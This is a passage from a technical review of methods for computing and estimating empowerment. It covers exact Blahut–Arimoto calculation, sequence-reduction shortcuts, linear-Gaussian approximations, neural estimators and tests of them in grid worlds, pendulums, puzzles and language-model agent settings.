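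An optimal source also never needs more sequences than there are outcomes. With 100 outcomes, 100 sequences are enough, even if the agent has 9.8 million. All optimal sources produce the same outcome distribution $r^*$, and among the sources that produce $r^*$, the optimal ones have the lowest $H(S'|A)$, which is linear in the probabilities $p(a)$. Finding an optimal source is therefore a linear program with one equation for each outcome, and such a program always has a solution with no more nonzero probabilities than equations.

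Those 100 are hard to find. The linear program requires $r^*$, which is unknown until the capacity problem is solved. Testing for mixtures requires solving a linear program for each row, and there may be no mixtures to find.

A program can instead run the algorithm on a small, guessed set of sequences. The result is a lower bound on empowerment, because removing inputs cannot raise capacity. One pass through all the sequences then gives the upper bound, the largest $d(a)$, and identifies which sequences to add if the gap between the bounds is too wide. This may replace hundreds of full passes with a few, but each full pass still has to go through every sequence.

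### When the order of actions does not matter

In open space with the same noise in every cell, each action adds a random displacement that does not depend on where the agent is. The total displacement then depends on how often the agent takes each action, but not on the order. With five actions, the number of different rows is at most

$$\binom{n+4}{4}$$

| Horizon | Ordered sequences | Combinations of counts |
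|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 126 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 15 | 30.5 billion | 3,876 |

At $n=15$ the agent can reach 481 cells, if slips never carry it more than one cell per step. A table with 3,876 rows and 481 columns takes only 15 MB.

This shortcut can fail when there are walls, because the order of moves can then affect where the agent ends up. Suppose a wall is directly east of the agent. If the agent moves east and then west, the wall blocks the first move and the agent ends one cell west of where it started. If it moves west and then east, it returns to its starting cell. With noise, order can matter in the same way for any sequence in which the agent might hit a wall.

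The shortcut works best where empowerment is least informative. In completely uniform space, every cell has the same empowerment. Walls, doors and objects create the differences between cells, but they also make the order of actions matter. Some of the saving can remain in a large room, because a program that compares distributions at each step will still merge beginnings of sequences that cannot have reached a wall.

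Symmetry reduces the computation less. The four corners of an empty square room have the same empowerment, so mapping the room requires computing it for only one of them. The symmetries of a square reduce the number of starting states by at most a factor of eight, which offsets little more than one extra step with five actions.

### Following only some of the sequences

When the exact reductions are not enough, modellers usually evaluate a small part of the full set:

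| Method | Problem | Steps | All sequences | Sequences evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding actions | Bicycle, five actions | 12 | 244 million | 125 |
| Holding actions | Acrobot, three actions | 20 | 3.5 billion | 243 |
| Keeping selected sequences | Grid, four actions | 15 | 1.07 billion | 33,792 |
| Random sampling | Block world, twelve actions | 15 | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 1,000 |

Jung and colleagues held each action for four simulation steps, so three actions covered 12 steps on the bicycle and five covered 20 on the acrobot. They did not measure how much empowerment holding actions left out.

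On an open grid, an agent that can stay put can reach 41 cells in four steps. If it has to repeat each action once, it makes only two choices and can reach 13 cells, all an even number of cells away horizontally and vertically. Its empowerment falls from 5.36 to 3.70 bits. Holding each action suits a pendulum better than a maze, because changing the torque slightly late usually makes little difference, while an agent that overshoots a doorway by one cell may miss it.

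In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv keep only selected action sequences. They first compute ordinary empowerment at a short horizon, typically under six steps. They group the sequences by outcome with the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. From each group they keep the sequence that belongs to it most clearly. They then extend the kept sequences by a few steps, select again and repeat.

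With four moves and 16 kept sequences, the first five steps require 1,024 sequences. Each further block of five steps requires 16 × 1,024, so 15 steps require 33,792 in total. The number of sequences now grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

The selection loses nothing as long as it removes only duplicates. In one example, 64 three-step sequences lead to 16 cells, and the method keeps one route to each. When the limit is 12 sequences, it drops the four cells with the most routes. With a tighter limit, it keeps cells that only one sequence can reach. With noise that gave each action a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the kept sequences ended further apart because neighbouring endpoints were harder to distinguish.

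The final set of 16 sequences can carry at most 4 bits. On an open grid, 15 moves without a "stay" action can reach 256 cells, which corresponds to 8 bits. A map of such capped values would hide most differences between good positions. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up empowerment as a measure of how desirable a state is, and used the method to find useful action sequences instead.

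*Random sampling.* In their block world, Salge and colleagues drew 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each state and counted the different locations where the agent ended up. If a random sequence leads to outcome $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the expected number of outcomes found in $m$ draws is

$$\sum_s \big[1-(1-p(s))^m\big]$$

The average estimate is approximately the logarithm of the average number of distinct outcomes in the sample. The estimate is too low until the sample includes every outcome, and the error depends on how rare the outcomes are. Salge and colleagues tested several distributions over ten outcomes, all with a true empowerment of 3.32 bits. If the outcomes are equally likely, 50 draws include nearly all of them. If one outcome has a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, 100 draws contain an average of 6.7 distinct outcomes, which gives an estimate of about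 2.75 bits.

Long horizons make the imbalance worse. On an open grid with five actions and $n=15$, 1,000 random sequences would reach only about 145 of the 481 reachable cells, because random moves mostly cancel out. The empowerment estimate would be about 7.2 bits instead of 8.9.

This error can change a greedy agent's choices because it differs between states. Sampling favours states whose outcomes can be reached by many action sequences, whereas the selection method of Anthony and colleagues keeps outcomes that few sequences reach. If only a few sequences cross a narrow bridge, a random sample can miss everything on the other side. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* therefore replaces uniform sampling with a tree search that concentrates on promising first actions.

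Salge and colleagues see some advantages in the bias. An outcome with many routes is harder to lose if something blocks one of them, and random errors can move a greedy agent away from a local maximum. These may be good reasons to use the estimate of empowerment for control, but they do not make it more accurate. The method also applies only to worlds without noise, where reaching an outcome once proves that the agent can reach it again.

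### Replacing the table with a matrix

Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, avoid listing sequences altogether. They treat a sequence of $n$ continuous actions as a vector $A$ and approximate the outcome near the starting state by

$$S' = K + TA + Z$$

where $K$ is the outcome without any action, the matrix $T$ describes how each action changes the outcome, and $Z$ is Gaussian noise. An extra step adds columns to $T$ instead of multiplying the number of inputs.

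After rescaling the noise to a variance of 1, they split the channel into independent parts by a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into separate directions and their strengths. If $\sigma_i$ is the strength in direction $i$, the capacity is

$$C = \max_{P_i}\sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\big(1+\sigma_i^2P_i\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_i \le P$$

Without the limit $P$ on the average squared size of the actions, the capacity would be infinite. (The paper prints $\sigma_i$ without the square, which is correct only if $\sigma_i$ stands for the squared singular value.) The best allocation, called water-filling, gives all the power to the strongest direction when $P$ is small and includes weaker directions as $P$ grows.

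This explains why a stronger motor can make the hanging pendulum score well. For a pendulum one metre long, with three steps of 0.3 seconds, their matrix gives:

| Position | $\sigma_1^2$ | $\sigma_2^2$ | Capacity at $P=1$ | Capacity at $P=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.533 | 0.007 | 0.31 bits | 5.12 bits |
| Hanging | 0.189 | 0.033 | 0.12 bits | 5.35 bits |

The upright position has higher empowerment when power is low, because only the stronger direction matters. With a lot of power, the agent uses both directions, and the hanging position has higher empowerment because its two directions are closer in strength.

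Salge and colleagues report that this method computes a full pendulum map in less than a second, while the methods based on Blahut–Arimoto take days for more than two steps. They used three and four steps; with fewer, the linear map is almost flat. The methods impose different limits on the agent's actions, so Salge and colleagues compare the shapes of the maps and give no error in bits.

The main source of error is the linear approximation, which gets worse with longer time steps and stronger actions. A collision can make the error arbitrarily large because the outcome changes abruptly. Unlike a calculation on a subset of sequences, the linear method can also overestimate empowerment. For example, if strong pushes in one direction all end against the same wall, a linear model still predicts a different endpoint for each.

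*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) allows nonlinear dynamics by passing the mean and variance of a Gaussian through a neural network. This method too avoids enumerating action sequences. It was aimed at robots with many continuous actions, but the only experiment was on a pendulum with known dynamics. The method uses a single Gaussian to describe the overall outcome distribution. If a pole can end up flat on either side, that Gaussian also covers all the angles in between, where the pole never stops.

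### Two billion inputs on one graphics card

Work on another channel shows how far better programs and hardware can extend the exact calculation. Pinto and Ribeiro computed the capacity of a deletion channel that keeps exactly $k$ randomly chosen bits of an $n$-bit string and doesn't mark where the others were. The channel has $2^n$ inputs, so computing its capacity involves the same difficulty as computing empowerment.

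Fertonani and Duman reached inputs of $n=17$ bits in 2010, and Rubinstein and Con reached $n=28$ for some values of $k$ in 2023. In 2026, Pinto and Ribeiro covered every $k$ for $n$ up to 29, and every $k$ up to 18 for $n=31$. Going from 17 to 31 bits multiplies the number of inputs by 16,384. For an agent with five actions, adding six steps multiplies the number of action sequences by about the same factor.

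The full table for $n=31$ and $k=18$ would take 4.5 petabytes, so the program never stores it. It keeps small tables for strings of half the length and combines their entries when needed. It also skips outputs that a given input cannot produce, and uses the fact that reversing a string or swapping its zeros and ones leaves the problem unchanged. The graphics card processes many inputs at once, and up to 1,024 threads share the work on each input.

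At $n=29$, an update took about 400 seconds when half the bits survived. The calculations needed up to 1,100 updates and took five days. At $n=31$ and $k=18$, an update took 2,500 seconds. For the slowest cases, Pinto and Ribeiro relaxed the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.05 bits, 500 times the tolerance Klyubin and colleagues used for the cart-pole.

Much of this carries over to empowerment. The values of $d(a)$ for different sequences do not depend on one another, so a graphics card can compute them in parallel, and a program can rebuild rows instead of storing them. The symmetries and the shortcut through half-length strings are specific to the deletion channel, though a Markov world allows a similar split at the state reached halfway through a sequence.

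For $n=29$ and $k=15$, the deletion channel has about 8.8 trillion pairs of an input and a possible output, so the program covered about 22 billion pairs per second. As a rough estimate, with five actions and 100 outcomes, one update for sequences of length $n=15$ would take a little over two minutes at that rate. A map of 100 states with 100 updates each would take about 16 days. At $n=20$, one update for a single starting state would take five days.

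## Using exact values to check approximate methods

Estimators for large worlds learn from sampled experience, because the number of action sequences soon becomes too large to list. The true empowerment in such worlds is unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against it. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, for example, judges its estimator by whether the maps look plausible. In a world with a few hundred states, a researcher can apply a stricter test by training the estimator on experience as usual, computing the exact values from the known dynamics, and comparing the estimates with the exact values state by state.

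### Values and order

A greedy agent simply picks the option with the highest estimated value, so the size of an estimator's errors is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. The table gives, in bits, the exact one-step values in the nine-cell room and two invented sets of estimates.

| Cell | Exact | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.58 | 1.08 | 1.60 |
| Middle of a side | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
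| Centre | 2.32 | 1.82 | 2.15 |

Estimator A is half a bit too low everywhere, yet a greedy agent using it still walks to the centre, as it would with the exact values. Estimator B is never wrong by more than 0.2 bits, but a greedy agent using it stops in the middle of a side.

Ranking the states correctly is enough for the greedy rule only if every move is deterministic. When moves are noisy, the rule averages over possible successors, so the differences between values matter too. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 2 bits, and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 bit or one worth 3.2 bits. The second action is better, because it averages 2.1 bits. An estimator that reports 2.5 instead of 3.2 still ranks all three states correctly, but it gives the second action an average of only 1.75 bits, so the rule wrongly picks the first. Planning agents and agents that add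 empowerment to a reward also depend on these differences.

### A learned decoder

Mohamed and Rezende were among the first to estimate empowerment with neural networks. They started from the function $F(p,q)$ that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm maximises in alternating steps. For a source $p$ and a decoder $q$, its distance from the capacity has two parts:

$$C - F(p,q) = \big[C - I(p)\big] + \sum_{s'} r(s')\,D\big(p(a|s')\,\|\,q(a|s')\big)$$

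The first part disappears when the source attains the capacity, and the second disappears when the decoder matches the true probabilities $p(a|s')$ of each sequence given the outcome. The exact algorithm removes the second part at every step with Bayes' rule. Mohamed and Rezende instead train a network to predict the action sequence from the starting and final states. Since neither part can be negative, $F$ is a lower bound on empowerment however inaccurate the network's predictions are. Belikov describes the same two parts for an agent's policy.

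The bound does not require a table of transition probabilities, because these probabilities enter $F$ only as weights in an average, which the agent can estimate by acting and recording what happens. The decoder also predicts the sequence one action at a time, so the computation it requires grows in proportion to the horizon.

The source needs a second approximation because the exact update divides by a sum over all sequences. Mohamed and Rezende train another network to imitate the updated source, together with a function of the state that approximates the logarithm of that sum. This function, up to a scaling factor, is their estimate of empowerment. They fit it by least squares, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound, even though the method starts from one.

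On the slippery floor, for example, an agent that has not moved chose "stay" with probability 3/4 under the optimal source. If the decoder network has learned 1/2 instead, $F$ drops from 0.322 to 0.171 bits, which is less than the 0.19 bits of a binary signal that flips a quarter of the time. An agent whose decoder was accurate for the signal but not for the floor would therefore prefer the signal, even though the floor has higher empowerment. Such uneven errors can easily arise, for instance if the agent has rarely visited one of the states.

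### The test of 2015

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with Blahut–Arimoto values in three static worlds: a large room, a cross-shaped room and a pair of rooms. Each had at most 400 states, and the horizon was five steps. The exact calculation used the agent's position, while the networks received only 20 × 20 pixel images.

The two sets of heat maps looked alike and had their peaks in the same places, at the centre of the room, at the centre of the cross and near the doors. For the pair of rooms, they also fitted a line:

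$$\text{estimate} = 1 \times \text{exact value} - 0.083 \text{ nats}, \qquad r^2 = 0.903$$

On average, then, the method understated the effective number of outcomes by about 8%, and the error did not grow with empowerment. (The paper also gives a correlation coefficient of 1.00. This appears to be the slope, since an $r^2$ of 0.903 means a correlation of 0.95.)

The scatter around the line matters more for a greedy agent than the offset does. The plot covers values from about 1.5 to 3 nats, or 4.5 to 20 effective outcomes. If the exact values are spread evenly over that range, the estimates typically deviate from the line by 0.14 nats, or 15% in the number of outcomes. Neighbouring cells with 18 and 20 outcomes differ by less than this, only 0.11 nats. Mohamed and Rezende concluded that the matching maps would lead to the same behaviour, but they did not compare the moves a greedy agent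 would make on each map. If the errors are similar in neighbouring cells, as they may well be for a smooth network, most of the moves would be the same.

Rooms are also an easy test, because an estimator can do well on them without maximising over action distributions. In the nine-cell room, the mutual information for uniformly random actions is 1.37 bits in a corner, 1.92 in the middle of a side and 2.32 in the centre. These values are in the right order, and their $r^2$ against the exact values is above 0.999. Only the slope, 1.3 instead of 1, shows that the maximisation was skipped. The slope of 1 reported in 2015 is therefore some evidence that the network improved its action distribution. A state where 99 actions have the same outcome and one has a different outcome would have tested this directly, because uniformly random actions give less than a tenth of the capacity there.

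The comparison covered only one horizon, and Mohamed and Rezende describe no noise in the three worlds. They then applied their method to worlds with flowing lava, a key and a predator, without exact values to check the estimates against. In rooms with boxes, the estimates did reproduce a pattern seen in exact calculations, with low empowerment around a fixed box and high empowerment near a movable one.

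### The upright pendulum as a test

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* argued in 2020 that learned lower bounds on empowerment are often biased and unstable in training. It also argued that nobody had checked whether these bounds keep what it calls the "essential property" of empowerment, which is that an agent seeking high empowerment ends up at an unstable balance point, such as a pendulum's upright position. The paper instead proposed learning the matrix of a linear-Gaussian channel from samples and computing that channel's capacity directly.

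With a ball in a box, agents trained with the new method, the 2015 method and a 2019 method by Karl and colleagues all learned to bring the ball to the centre. With the pendulum, only the new method consistently kept it balanced. When the input was images, the 2015 method did not give the upright position a high value. The 2019 method produced a map much like the reference, but its agent still failed to balance the pendulum reliably. A map that looks right can evidently still be too flat, too rough or too changeable during training for an agent to use. The new method's average estimates also varied less across ten training runs than those of the other methods.

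This is good evidence about which method balances a pendulum, but weaker evidence about accuracy. The paper's "ground truth" is a three-step linearised pendulum with Gaussian noise, the kind of channel the new estimator assumes. It is also open loop, whereas the 2019 method allows feedback and so estimates a different quantity.

True empowerment need not peak at the upright position, since a strong motor can give the hanging position the higher value. An estimator that ranks the hanging position higher may therefore be correct for its noise and motor strength. A fairer comparison would give every method the same actions and noise, and use a Blahut–Arimoto calculation as the reference. This would be feasible, since the pendulum of Jung and colleagues had only 125 action sequences.

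### Language-model agents in two puzzles

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, worked with agents that read a description of a puzzle and write down their next move. Their main quantity is effective empowerment, the information that the agent's own choices carry about its future:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[I_\pi(A;S_+|s)\big]$$

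Here $A$ is the next action under the agent's policy $\pi$, $S_+$ is the state after a random delay, and the average is over the states the agent visits. The formula contains no maximization, so an agent that always moves east scores zero wherever it is.

One puzzle was a five-by-five grid with boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks and three rods, it has 81 configurations. The estimator turns each text into a vector and trains a network to pick the observation that came later out of a batch of others. It does this with and without knowledge of the action, and the difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the later observation.

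To get reference values, Song and colleagues counted how often each action in each state led to each later state and computed the mutual information from those frequencies. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.80 to 0.94. They then had a language model reword the descriptions so that the same state could appear in many phrasings. The table gives the root-mean-square error per state in bits.

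| Method | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| Estimator, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

Counting fails when wording varies because it treats every new phrasing as a new state. The estimator handles varied wording well, but its errors are large compared with the empowerment it estimates. For scale, an agent on the four-disk puzzle in a related experiment had an average effective empowerment of 0.29 bits. The estimator's ranking of states is therefore more reliable than its values.

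The reference is also not fully exact, because it is computed from the agents' recorded games, and frequencies from small samples tend to overstate mutual information. The agreement shows that the estimator can recover from text roughly the same values that counting recovers from the underlying states. The rules of both puzzles give the exact result of every move, so a stronger check could have used those rules and sampled only the agent's choices.

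Song and colleagues use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm separately, to calculate the maximum empowerment that any choice of actions could achieve. They varied the number of boxes on a four-by-four grid from four to seven and the number of disks from three to five. As the puzzles got harder, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, and so did their rewards. This comparison helps evaluate the agents, but it does not test the estimator.

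When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in writing before each move, effective empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The maximum stayed the same because the grid and its rules had not changed, so the two quantities need separate names.

The algorithm computed that maximum to a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ bits, but it used transition probabilities estimated from sampled runs, and the tolerance does not cover errors in those estimates. The procedure also seems to optimise only the choice of first action, while the moves that follow come from sampling. If those later moves are random, the result is not a strict upper bound, because an agent's first move east is easier to recognise later if it keeps going east than if it wanders.

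### Larger worlds

The 2015 and 2020 methods both passed the ball-in-a-box test. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran both again in larger simulations in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. A four-legged robot in a closed arena should have moved to the middle, but it barely moved with either method. When only the position of a ball counted as the outcome, neither method reliably brought the robot to the ball. They point out that the 2020 method needs samples of many different action sequences in the high-empowerment regions, and that these become harder to collect as dimensions are added. A small room hardly tests this, because even an agent that explores poorly soon visits every cell.

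They judged all the methods by outside measures such as the robot's distance from the centre, because trivial behaviour can also produce high mutual information. In one variant of their own method, which counted all 42 of the simulation's variables as outcomes, the agent scored highly by making tiny movements that its classifier could tell apart. The estimate may still have been accurate, because even tiny movements can have distinguishable outcomes when there is little noise. Song and colleagues found something similar in a customer-service benchmark where agents completed only 3–7% of the tasks. The smaller models invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages, which raised their effective empowerment. We can't tell from poor behaviour alone whether the estimate was wrong or the agent accurately maximised something unhelpful.

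A map with nearly the same value everywhere is just as ambiguous. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, one of the older methods gave its maximum value, the logarithm of the number of skills, almost everywhere. This can be correct when there is no noise, as the paper's own analysis of deterministic skills shows, even though it looks like a failure. The average value from the paper's new estimator hardly changed when the action noise varied by a factor of 1,000, although less noise should normally make outcomes easier to tell apart. The fixed width of the Gaussians in its learned representation, rather than the noise, may limit how finely it distinguishes outcomes. Exact values for a small grid at several noise levels would show whether the flat map and the insensitivity to noise are correct.

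Even a small grid may not provide an exact reference when agents react to what they observe. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on a five-by-five grid with reactive plans as inputs. Five actions and 25 cells allow up to $5^{25}$ such plans, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$. For each starting cell, they drew 500 random reward functions, found the best plan for each function, and ran the algorithm on those plans alone. The results are lower bounds on empowerment, so an estimate above them could be more accurate than the reference.
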